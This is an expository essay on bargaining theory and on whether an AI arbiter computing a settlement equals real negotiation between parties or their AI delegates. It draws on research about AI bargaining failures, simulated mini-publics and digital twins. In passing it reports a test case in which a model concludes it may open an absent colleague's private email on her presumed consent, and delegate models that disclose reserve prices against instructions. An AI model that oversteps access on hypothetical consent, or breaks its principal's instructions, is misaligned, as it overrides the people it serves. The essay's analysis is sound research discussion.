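# What simulated negotiation loses compared with actual negotiation among independent agents

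## What is the difference between computing a bargain and reaching one?

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from a deal, but who want different deals, settle on one. A firm and a union bargain over wages, two states over a tariff, and a divorcing couple over a house. The parties usually negotiate themselves or send someone to do it for them. But if a single capable AI system served both sides and had good information about what each wanted, it could work out the deal they would have struck and put it into effect without anyone making an offer.

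The principals, or parties, are the people, organisations or states whose interests are at stake. An arbiter is a single AI system that works out a settlement for several principals, while a delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for only one. In actual negotiation, separate principals, or delegates answerable to them, exchange offers and can refuse them. In simulated negotiation, the arbiter computes how the principals would bargain or what they would agree to. The result is a computed settlement, a set of terms that exists whether or not anyone has accepted it. A principal's outside option is what that principal gets if there is no deal.

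### The bargaining problem

The mathematics of bargaining goes back to Nash (1950), who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* how much each of two individuals should expect to gain when they can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. His idealised individuals are highly rational, can each compare their own desires accurately, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes.

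Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes how an analyst turns a real negotiation into a problem of this kind. The analyst lists every possible agreement, works out what follows if the parties fail to agree, and estimates how much each party values each of these outcomes. From then on only the values matter, and the negotiation becomes a set of points, one for each possible deal and one for no deal. Kıbrıs notes that a deal needs everyone's agreement, whereas any party can bring about the no-deal outcome alone.

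The values are utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. A utility scale has no natural zero and no natural unit, rather like a temperature scale. Nash set the zero at the no-deal outcome and showed that four conditions then leave only one possible answer, now known as the Nash bargaining solution. It is the deal that maximises

(A's utility − A's outside option) × (B's utility − B's outside option).

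The first of the conditions, or axioms, is efficiency, which means the parties never settle on a deal when another available deal would make both of them better off. Symmetry means that if the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance means that changing the units of a party's utility does not change the deal. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the parties would pick a certain deal from a set of options, they would still pick it after some of the other options were removed.

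The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each party. No available deal can then give utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the (1, 1) deal, and the lottery would have a product above 1. So all the available deals fit inside a bigger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the two utilities add up to 2. In the bigger set, efficiency and symmetry require the solution to be (1, 1). That point is also in the original set, so by independence it is the solution there too. The argument relies heavily on independence, the axiom economists have disputed most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from different axioms.

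Suppose A and B can divide 100, in thousands of pounds, if they agree on how. A's outside option is 20 and B's is 0, so a deal creates a surplus of 80. Suppose also that each values money in proportion to its amount. An even split gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 50, for a product of 1,500. A 70/30 split gives 50 × 30, also 1,500. A 60/40 split gives 40 × 40, or 1,600, the highest product of any split. A gets 60 and B gets 40, so each is 40 better off than without a deal. Nash found that, in general, two bargainers make the same money profit when money can serve as the utility scale for both.

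The answer depends on the inputs. If B dislikes risk, so that B's utility is the square root of the money received, the same rule now gives A about 73 and B about 27. In a similar example from Kıbrıs, a country negotiates with the European Union over the tariff it may keep during accession. When the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff in the Nash solution falls from a half to a third.

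Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economists often plug outside options into Nash's formula naively. On their strategic analysis, an outside option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would leave to take it. A would not give up 50 from an even split to leave with 20, so B has no reason to offer A more because of the threat. In their experiment, this prediction did well compared with the conventional one. The 60/40 answer is therefore right if the parties settle because talks might collapse for good, leaving A with 20 and B with nothing. If A could keep negotiating indefinitely and would have to choose to leave, 50/50 is the better forecast.

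### The same case as a negotiation

Suppose instead that A and B negotiate. A opens by asking for 80, and B offers 50. A refuses and tells B that, if they fail to agree, a buyer will pay 20 for A's part alone. B doubts this and asks for written proof, so A produces the buyer's letter. B then goes up to 55 and mentions a debt A didn't know about, which falls due at the end of the month. A proposes 60/40, with B's 40 paid first. B thinks it over overnight and accepts.

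A and B reached the division that the formula gave, but much of what happened between them has no counterpart in the calculation. A rejected a 50/50 split, which appears in the calculation only as a point with a product of 1,500. A proved a fact that B had only heard asserted. B volunteered information that added the order of payment to what they were bargaining over. On the last night, both knew that B could still refuse. When B accepted A's offer, each made the other a promise. Each also learned something about how the other behaves under pressure, which will matter if they deal again.

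Researchers who study negotiation build such events into their experiments. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models negotiate in scenarios from business-school courses, defines negotiation as an interactive search for an agreement that all parties prefer to walking away. Each side's preferences and outside option are private. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and if they don't agree, each falls back on its outside option. Sessions between students and an AI model also included an explicit step in which each side accepted or rejected the written terms.

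They also had 23 pairs of business students who had just finished a course in negotiation negotiate a job offer involving several issues. On average, the pairs secured about 87 per cent of the joint gain that the scenario allowed. This shortfall need not breach Nash's efficiency axiom, which rules out a deal only when another would be better for both sides. But an arbiter meant to reproduce the agreements the students would have reached would have to reproduce the shortfall too.

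### Nash's two routes

The question of how a calculated bargain relates to a negotiated one is older than AI. Nash raised it in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a RAND Corporation paper that derived his solution in two ways. He started first from axioms about what a solution should be like, and then from a model of the negotiation in which the players' steps become moves in a game and each player looks after himself. Economists call these the axiomatic and strategic approaches. In the published version, quoted in Serrano's *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (2004), Nash called the two complementary: "Each helps to justify and clarify the other."

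Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe Nash's negotiation model and a problem with it. Two players, A and B, name their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what he asked for; otherwise there is no deal. If A is sure that B will demand 25, A does best to demand 75, and if B is sure that A will demand 75, B does best to demand 25. So 75/25 is stable, but by the same reasoning so is 60/40, and so is nearly every other split that leaves A with more than 20. Nash addressed this by giving demands that add up to slightly too much some chance of success. As that chance shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution. Other game theorists disliked this device, and Anbarci and Sun quote Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 called it "a completely artificial mathematical escape".

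Later models did better. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game, the players take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. Anbarci and Sun report that as the time between offers shrinks, the outcome converges on a version of the Nash solution in which the more patient player gets the larger share. Research on such links, known as the Nash program, has continued since. Serrano's rough yearly counts in a later survey add up to 69 papers between 2006 and 2020.

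The strategic approach is itself a calculation, so these results do not prove that computing a bargain is the same as negotiating one. The approach represents offers and refusals that no one actually makes, and the economist who writes the game decides in advance which moves exist. Nash conceded, in the passage that Serrano quotes, that no such game can include every bargaining device and that the modeller has to formalise and restrict the process. A modeller leaves out moves like B's remark about the debt, because the modeller does not know about the debt either.

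### Three ways to compute a bargain

An arbiter could compute a bargain by applying a formula to preferences that the parties report. This applies the axiomatic approach. The arbiter asks A and B what they want and what they would have without a deal, and returns a split, such as 60/40. The method requires true reports but no theory of how A and B haggle.

The arbiter could instead build a model of each party and let the models negotiate. This is closer to the strategic approach, but with much more detailed players than Nash's. The arbiter then needs to know both what A and B want and how they bargain, including who bluffs, who gets tired, and who would rather lose money than feel cheated. The result may be a 65/35 split because the model of A is stubborn, or there may be no deal.

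Or the arbiter could predict the outcome from past behaviour. If a thousand pairs in a similar position have settled at around 55/45, it returns 55/45. This method doesn't need to explain why people settled there, and if past deals were lopsided because one side was usually desperate, the prediction will be lopsided too.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction. They want AI systems to act on agreements that the affected people would endorse, and they separate actual bargaining from simulated ("virtual") bargaining and from "cached" results reused from earlier cases, which closely resemble prediction from the past. They measure outcomes by the Nash product and suggest that a system pick the method with the highest expected product after a deduction for the resources it uses. Rules use few resources,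 simulated bargains use many, and actual bargaining uses the most. They consider actual bargaining crucial in novel situations where several parties need a definitive agreement.

The researchers tested part of this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Models told to simulate a negotiation matched the answer key almost perfectly, but the researchers had written the key themselves, based on their own view of an ideal agreement. The test shows that a model can follow the reasoning, but not whether the file's owner would have agreed.

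Another weakness of simulation is that the result depends on the model and software used. When Zhu and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate the students' job-offer scenario, pairs of GPT-5 secured 96 per cent of the available joint gain and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 secured 80 per cent. Adding software to track the state of the talks and plan ahead raised the Claude pairs' share to 90 per cent. This evidence is indirect, because the models were playing assigned roles rather than imitating particular people. Still, the deals differed even though the preferences and outside options were the same throughout.

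The phrase "the deal they would strike" is also ambiguous, whichever method the arbiter uses. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can describe what negotiators will do or prescribe, as an arbitrator does, what they ought to accept. The difference matters when the parties have unequal bargaining power. A weighted version of Nash's formula drops the symmetry axiom and divides the surplus in proportion to that power. If A has three quarters of the power, A ends up with 80 and B with 20. An arbiter forecasting the deal should return 80/20, while one aiming for fairness might well return 60/40. But the 60/40 split is not what the parties would have agreed, so the arbiter should not justify it as the deal they would have made.

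### The equivalence claim

Suppose an arbiter accurately computes the deal the parties would strike. The claim that implementing this deal is equivalent to letting them strike it contains four separate claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

The computation arrives at the same terms the parties would have reached. In the example, both the computation and the negotiation end at 60/40. All the theorems above are about the terms of the bargain, and the original one assumes that the parties know each other's tastes completely.

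A computed bargain may not leave the parties with the same knowledge as a negotiated one. After negotiating, A knows about B's debt and B has seen the buyer's letter. If an arbiter computes the bargain instead, the arbiter may know both of these things, but A and B are told only two numbers.

A computed settlement may not bind the parties as an agreement would. If B later complains about a bargain they reached, A can answer "you accepted this", but if the bargain was only computed, A can only answer "you would have accepted this". That appeals to hypothetical consent, and philosophers disagree about whether hypothetical consent gives A any claim on B.

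A computed bargain and a negotiated one may not last equally long, even if their terms are the same. B's position may improve next year, or A's buyer may disappear, and one of them will then wish for different terms. Whether they still keep to 60/40 could depend on how they came to it.

Even if an arbiter gets the terms exactly right, B could feel that they were imposed. If the arbiter instead asks A and B to approve the terms, the pair could live with them contentedly for twenty years, even if the terms are slightly wrong.

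Bargaining theory cannot decide the last three parts, because its models leave out the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Nash wrote in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) that the formal game retains only the minimum of information necessary for the solution. As Kıbrıs explains, two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same no-deal point therefore count as the same problem, however different they are physically. By that standard, the haggling over the letter and the debt, once the analyst has reduced it to payoffs, is the same problem as the arithmetic that ended in 1,600. The model assumes this equivalence, which is safe enough for an economist who only wants to know the split. Nash also assumed that the players could enforce whatever they agreed, and wrote that this called for "a sort of umpire". Serrano comments that the axiomatic theory recommends payoffs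 but does not cover how to impose them. An arbiter that imposes its own settlement is also acting as the umpire, and the derivation of 60/40 gives it no right to do so.

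## Why let a single AI compute the settlement?

An arbiter with no right to impose its terms may still be worth consulting, because the alternative is sometimes a fight. Workers strike, companies sue each other and states go to war, and afterwards they still have to agree on terms. Agreeing on those terms at the start would have spared them the losses from fighting.

### How rational parties end up fighting

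Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, treats this waste as the central puzzle of war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is worth 40 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions, even when a leader expects to gain from war on balance. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the states can't find such a deal or can't rely on it.

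One obstacle is that leaders have private information about their own forces and resolve, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting it. Talking may not solve this, because a weak state has reason to make the same claims as a strong one. States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, and a historian whom Fearon cites suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been the reason. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a more accurate view. Fearon notes a parallel in research on lawsuits, where litigants go to an expensive trial because each has private information about the strength of its own case.

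The other main obstacle is commitment. Two states may see a deal that both prefer to war, but if one will later have reason to break it, perhaps because its power is growing, the other may not dare to accept. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne. He found indivisibility a less compelling explanation for war, since states can usually offer payments, bring in other issues or take turns. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems too. Two claimants could draw lots for a throne, for example, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

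An arbiter could help with both obstacles. If each state opened its files to the arbiter, the arbiter could look for a deal without showing either state the other's secrets. If it could also enforce the deal, neither state would need to trust the other. But a state that bluffs its rival has much the same reason to bluff the arbiter, and it may not want to give the arbiter the power to enforce a deal.

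Negotiations with these obstacles do not always fail. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, parties who negotiate over something very valuable run a risk of failure that they cannot foresee or remove by negotiating well, which is a reason to consider an arbiter.

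### Why better negotiators may not be enough

Each party could instead have its own highly capable AI delegate. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that even superintelligent delegates could fail to agree. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to nuclear war even though they would have considered it a moral catastrophe. He doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid it.

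Separate delegates can fail to agree because there is more than one reasonable standard for an acceptable deal. Suppose A and B send delegates to divide their 100. A's delegate applies Nash's formula and insists on 60. B's delegate follows Binmore and colleagues, ignores A's outside option of 20, and insists on 50. The demands add up to 110, so there is no deal, and A leaves with 20 and B with nothing. Neither delegate has miscalculated, and economists have defended both standards.

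B's delegate could give in, since 40 is better than nothing, but a delegate that accepts whatever it is offered is easy to exploit. Torges suggests that developers might therefore build in a commitment to refuse unfair offers, or that a system might acquire one in training, for example by imitating people who have it.

Delegates may also start with different beliefs, or priors. For example, one may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is bluffing. In machine learning, priors can depend on chance factors, such as the random numbers used to initialize a system or the opponents it met in training, and Torges argues that later experience won't necessarily make them converge.

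Torges finds a human parallel in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In research he cites by Henrich and colleagues, Western students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Some evidence suggests that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could explain it equally well.

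If the delegates tried to agree on a standard before discussing the split, they would face a new bargain that could fail in the same way, because each standard favours one of them. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He grants that sufficiently reasonable systems might agree on axioms through argument, as Nash hoped economists would, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

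*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026), also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a bargaining failure that can occur without private information or broken promises. Before they bargain, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, can each commit to a procedure for making demands. Alice's procedure might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob will eventually give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight if Bob refuses. Committing early benefits an agent if the other learns of the commitment in time and adapts. But each agent chooses without knowing for certain what the other will choose, and may even block incoming information so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 per cent and Bob to demanding 70, both fall back on what they do when bargaining fails, which may be conflict.

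Binding promises would have helped Fearon's states, but here they cause the harm. DiGiovanni does not estimate how often this would happen, and the model leaves out reputation, which might discourage reckless commitments. The model also suggests that an arbiter would face the same problem if Bob could bind himself, before the arbiter started work, to reject anything below 70.

Even when delegates reach a deal, it may be lopsided. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes research by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues on markets in which buyers and sellers both use AI agents. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 per cent of their profit. Another agent agreed to pay \$900 for a phone when its buyer hoped to spend \$500. The models tested are now old,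 but a gap between cheap and expensive delegates can persist even as both improve.

A single arbiter brings the same skill to both sides. This advantage disappears if the arbiter has to predict the deal that the parties' own delegates would strike, because an accurate prediction would include the 2 per cent. The Stanford result supports an arbiter that applies a fair rule rather than one that predicts a deal.

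### One joint system or several compatible ones

Torges considers two ways for AI developers to prevent these failures in advance. They could build separate systems with compatible features, for instance by agreeing on the rewards and opponents they use in training, or they could build one system together. The joint system would be an arbiter among its developers because it would have to trade off their conflicting goals. If all the developers take part, there would be no bargaining between AI systems that could fail. Torges adds that this agreement would be harder for the developers to back out of and would stop them from racing each other.

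Torges tends to favour the joint system, particularly in a close race. But someone still has to decide how the system should combine the developers' goals, and if that proves too difficult or has bad side effects, the joint system could be the worse option. Pooling resources might also speed up AI development in general. He leaves for future work the question of whether such agreements are a good idea overall, and giving one system so much power is a further danger.

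Torges is also unsure that developers would choose a single system. Merging two organisations creates a lasting management burden, whereas compatible standards largely enforce themselves, because a developer who departs from them suffers the resulting conflicts along with everyone else. He knew of no real case in which rivals had merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem; they had preferred agreements and conventions.

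The developers would also have to bargain over the joint system, including how much weight it gives to each developer's goals. So an arbiter replaces many later negotiations with one early negotiation. Torges gives a reason to think the early one is easier. Developers today know that conflict would be terrible but not which arrangement will favour them, so they have less to fight over. Similarly, A and B would find it easier to agree on an arbiter before A had found a buyer and B had run up a debt.

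### Proposals for simulating agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would direct an AI system by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Some conflicts that rest on ignorance or a lack of contact might then disappear. But the system would follow the wishes of improved versions of the parties, and the actual parties might not recognise the result as theirs.

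Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) offers something that engineers could start building with language models. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, took as his starting point the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. His proposal has four steps:

1. Collect questions on which reasonable people disagree because they value different things, starting with how a chatbot should answer difficult requests.
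2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions with help from AI assistants, and record what they say and decide. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a discussion, then combine their conclusions into an answer.

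The argument for simulation here is cost. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much to hold one for each of the millions of value judgements that AI systems make. By his estimate, a dollar would buy dozens of hours of simulated discussion even in 2023. He imagined a ChatGPT button that would let a user object to an answer and start a simulated mini-public. The user could read the whole discussion or join it, and if the outcome went against ChatGPT's answer, the case could go to human reviewers.

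Simulation also lets researchers do things that are difficult with people. They can rerun a discussion with different participants to see whether the answer changes. They can use quadratic voting, which lets a minority put more votes on the questions it cares about most, while preventing voters from trading votes. They can also make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they represent, although Leike points out that this makes them less faithful.

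Leike did not intend his proposal to replace human decisions, and wanted people involved in all the important ones. He conceded that most people would take no part in the process and few would understand the technology. The outcome would depend heavily on the method of combining views, and language models might fall back on stereotypes or fail to change their minds as people do. If a decision turned out badly, there would be no one to blame. His proposal is more modest than Yudkowsky's because it imitates the values people have now. When people change their minds, the developers have to record new discussions. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, describe later projects that have language models stand in for individuals in a democratic procedure, generally by predicting their judgements on policy proposals.

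### When simulation is worth its cost

Leike's cost argument becomes a formula in resource-rational contractualism, the approach that Levine and colleagues recommend for AI systems. The system picks the method with the highest expected value of

(product of the parties' gains) − (cost of the method).

The resources needed to compute a settlement include computing time, storage for rules and the effort of getting information from people. Suppose a simple rule would give A and B an even split, with a product of 1,500, while a simulated negotiation would find the 60/40 split, with a product of 1,600. The simulation is worthwhile if the extra resources it needs are valued at less than 100 on the same scale.

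It is hard to say what that 100 measures. The comparison depends on the units used for each party's utility, although Nash's solution does not. If B's gains are in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the difference between the two products grows to 100,000 while the costs stay the same. So the designer has to choose the units, and that choice affects how often the system asks anyone. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several ways to formalise their idea.

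Half of the 240 cases in their experiment were easy and half were hard. In the hard cases, breaking a rule does slight harm and benefits everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the easy cases, it does serious harm for a small benefit to one party. The researchers gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) four kinds of prompt. In one, they asked for only a yes or no. In the other three, they told the model to apply obvious rules, to simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or to choose between those two methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

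All four prompts did well on the easy cases. On the hard ones, applying rules often gave the wrong answer, and answering with a bare yes or no was noticeably less accurate than on the easy ones. Simulated bargaining was nearly perfect on both sets but produced the most tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Letting the model choose its method gave high accuracy with a moderate number of tokens.

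In one hard case, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away and can't be reached. The team's bonuses and Chloe's job security depend on the email. DeepSeek R1 answered no both when asked directly whether the assistant should retrieve it and when told to apply rules. When told to simulate a negotiation, it reasoned that Chloe would probably consent and answered yes.

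The answer in the researchers' key was also yes. They had written the key by asking what would be mutually beneficial, and in the bargaining prompt they told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The bargaining prompt therefore contained the standard they used to mark the answers, while the rule-based prompt forbade that kind of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also helped write the cases. To find out what a real Chloe would say, or what terms real negotiators would reach, researchers would have to put the same disputes to people. Leike suggested such a check for his own proposal, a comparison with the decisions of real mini-publics, and called it both the closest to what matters and the most expensive.

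Levine and colleagues reserve actual bargaining for novel cases with several parties, but they leave open how a system should recognise such a case and hand it back to the people involved. When they let the models choose between the other methods, they told them to apply rules if a case was routine or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. Leike would use simulation for the many value questions that nobody has time to put to a real mini-public. The conflicts that concern Fearon, Torges and DiGiovanni are few, large and often without precedent. An arbiter could prevent the most harm in these conflicts, but they are also the ones in which Leike, like Levine and colleagues, would want the parties themselves to take part.

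## Would an accurate simulation arrive at the same terms?

An arbiter that settles a conflict by computation can defend its terms by claiming that A and B would have reached them anyway. The claim fails if the arbiter has misjudged A or B. It also fails if there is no single deal they would have reached, even when the arbiter knows them both perfectly.

### Two reasonable rules, two answers

Suppose A and B divide 100, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. A values money in proportion to its amount. B dislikes risk, and B's utility is the square root of the money received. The arbiter knows all of this for certain.

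If A gets x, Nash's rule selects the x that maximizes x × √(100 − x), which gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3.

The rival rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky starts from the most each party could hope for, which is a utility of 100 for A and of √100, or 10, for B. It then gives both parties the same fraction of that maximum:

x / 100 = √(100 − x) / 10.

The solution gives A about 61.8 and B about 38.2, so each party gets 61.8 per cent of its best possible utility.

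A will favour Nash's rule and B will favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and each has a decent argument. Suppose a new law stops A from taking more than 70. Under Nash's rule, A still gets 66.7, because that outcome remains available and the axiom of independence makes the lost options irrelevant. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's share drops from 61.8 to 49.7, because the law lowers the most A could get. A can fairly object to losing 12 because of a limit that was above A's share to begin with.

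B can answer with a different case. Suppose both utilities run from 0 to 100 and Nash's rule picks a deal worth 75 to each party. Then a new deal becomes available, worth 100 to A and 70 to B. With lotteries between the new deal and B's favourite, the parties can now give B at least as much as before, and usually more, for any given gain to A. Nash's rule picks the new deal, since 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so the improvement in B's opportunities lowers B's payoff from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with an axiom, monotonicity, that rules this out. Their solution would raise both parties to about 77.

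Other rules compare the two parties' utilities directly. An arbiter could choose the deal with the largest total utility, or the one that gives both parties equal utility gains. These rules need a common scale for utility. The table shows A's share of the original 100 when B's utility is measured on two different scales.

| Rule | B's utility runs from 0 to 10 | B's utility runs from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
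| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Largest total utility | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Equal utility gains | 9.5 | 61.8 |

B's preferences are the same in both columns. People who think fairness depends on how much better off each party becomes will want a rule like this, but the arbiter then has to choose the units for measuring that, as it would with Levine and colleagues' formula.

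The first two rules differ by less than 5, and B would much rather have either than nothing. They give the same result when the parties are dividing a fixed sum and both value money in proportion to its amount, which may be nearly true of two large firms in a commercial dispute. They differ when one party fears risk more than the other, as a poor party facing a rich one often does.

### Who speaks first

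The arbiter could simulate the negotiation instead of choosing a rule, but then it has to choose a procedure. Suppose it uses Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. Both parties now value money in proportion to its amount, and 100 received one round later is worth 90 today to A and 80 to B. Their discount factors are therefore 0.9 and 0.8, which means A is more patient.

When A makes an offer, B can refuse and make the next one. A therefore offers B just enough that B gains nothing by waiting, and B does the same to A. Write a for A's share of the whole when A is making the offer, and b for B's share when B is making it. Then

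a = 1 − 0.8b and b = 1 − 0.9a.

Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 0.714 and b ≈ 0.357. If A makes the first offer, A gets 71.4. If B makes it, B gets 35.7 and A gets 64.3. In both cases the other party accepts at once. So 7.1 of the 100 depends on who makes the first offer, even though the people, their preferences and their patience are the same.

A deadline matters far more. If the talks end after a single offer from A, and B cares only about money, B will accept even a tiny amount, so A keeps nearly 100. If B can make one counter-offer before the talks end, B could wait and take everything, which is worth 80 to B today, so A has to offer 80 and keeps 20. If A can make one more offer after that, A keeps 92.

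The most principled solution is to make the rounds very short while keeping each side's daily discount rate the same. This removes the advantage of speaking first, so A gets about 67.9 whoever starts. But A gets more than half only because A is more patient, and nobody waits for a computation that takes seconds. The arbiter could still use the patience that A and B would have shown in real talks, in which case B gets less for being impatient although no time has passed. Or it could treat them as equally patient and divide the money evenly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, treats the discount factor as having a different economic meaning when both bargainers are language models.

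### Predicting what a particular person would choose

So far the arbiter has known that B's utility is a square root. With real parties it would have to work out what they want and how they behave, perhaps from interviews and records.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this on 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) each person's interview transcript and survey answers, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions whose answers it had not been shown. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later so the researchers could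 measure how consistent people's own answers were.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations gave the same answer as the person they simulated 72.8 per cent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent, and simulations given only demographic facts scored 60.4 per cent.

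The extra information did not help in the games, where players decided how much money to share, whether to trust a partner and whether to cooperate. None of the games involves haggling, but deciding whether to accept an offer has more in common with them than with answering a survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed the participants' choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographic facts and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The simulated players also favoured the most profitable choices more than the real ones did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand their own values but not what they do when money or reputation is at stake.

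The simulations also exaggerated people's reactions. In five psychology experiments on questions such as how fairness affects emotions, the best-informed simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. If an arbiter's model of B overreacted to a stingy offer, the arbiter might rule out deals that the real B would have accepted.

Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that receive a long record of one person's answers. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 holds over 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. Twins built from it predicted new answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports as about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark. Researchers calculate such figures by dividing the twin's accuracy by people's accuracy in repeating their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that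 a score of 1 means the twin reproduces a person's answers as accurately as the person does two weeks later.

The twins did much worse in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which compared their answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar with personality questionnaires, and warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured an individual.

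Peng and colleagues give an example of how personal information can help without making predictions more accurate. Two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. The twins get the order right but are off by one point each, as the demographic model is. An arbiter needs the right level, because knowing that B is keener to sell than most people does not reveal the lowest price B would take.

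The errors may also favour one side, because the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. An arbiter that relied on them might represent a landlord better than a tenant. Richer data seems to reduce this difference. In Park and colleagues' study, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were under 3 percentage points, no larger than the gaps in how consistently the participants answered.

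### Predicting how people bargain

Even an arbiter that knew exactly what both parties wanted could be wrong about how they negotiate. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, isolated this problem by assigning each player's preferences. In their game, three players trade coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour. One player proposes a swap and the others accept or refuse. The researchers had 216 people play for real money, then replayed the same starting positions with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that revise their estimates of the other players' values after each response.

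With three colours, the human groups secured 59 per cent of the largest possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o secured 62 per cent, but they reached these similar totals through different trades. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, whereas GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. These early trades often left the models without the chips they needed for better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, yet they secured the most, up to 80 per cent.

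A simulation could therefore get the joint gain right but divide it wrongly, and the parties are arguing about the division. Qian and colleagues used models from 2024, so later models may not share the habits they found. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2026 study in which language models were again more inclined to agree than people were, which raised joint gains but may have made the division less equal.

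In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining opened near the middle of the price range both sides could accept and settled there, at \$230,000. Small OpenAI models playing the buyer all opened at \$225,000, the seller's minimum. Several models playing the seller revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

Stronger models can depart from human behaviour by bargaining too well. When trained business students negotiated the price of a property with GPT-5 in a study by Zhu and colleagues, the model took 60.3 per cent of the gain. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8 per cent, a lead that could be due to chance. GPT-5 was playing to win and had not been asked to imitate a student. Still, if it bargained as it did over the property, it would represent a buyer well but simulate one poorly, unless the arbiter could get it to bargain worse in the same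 way that buyer does.

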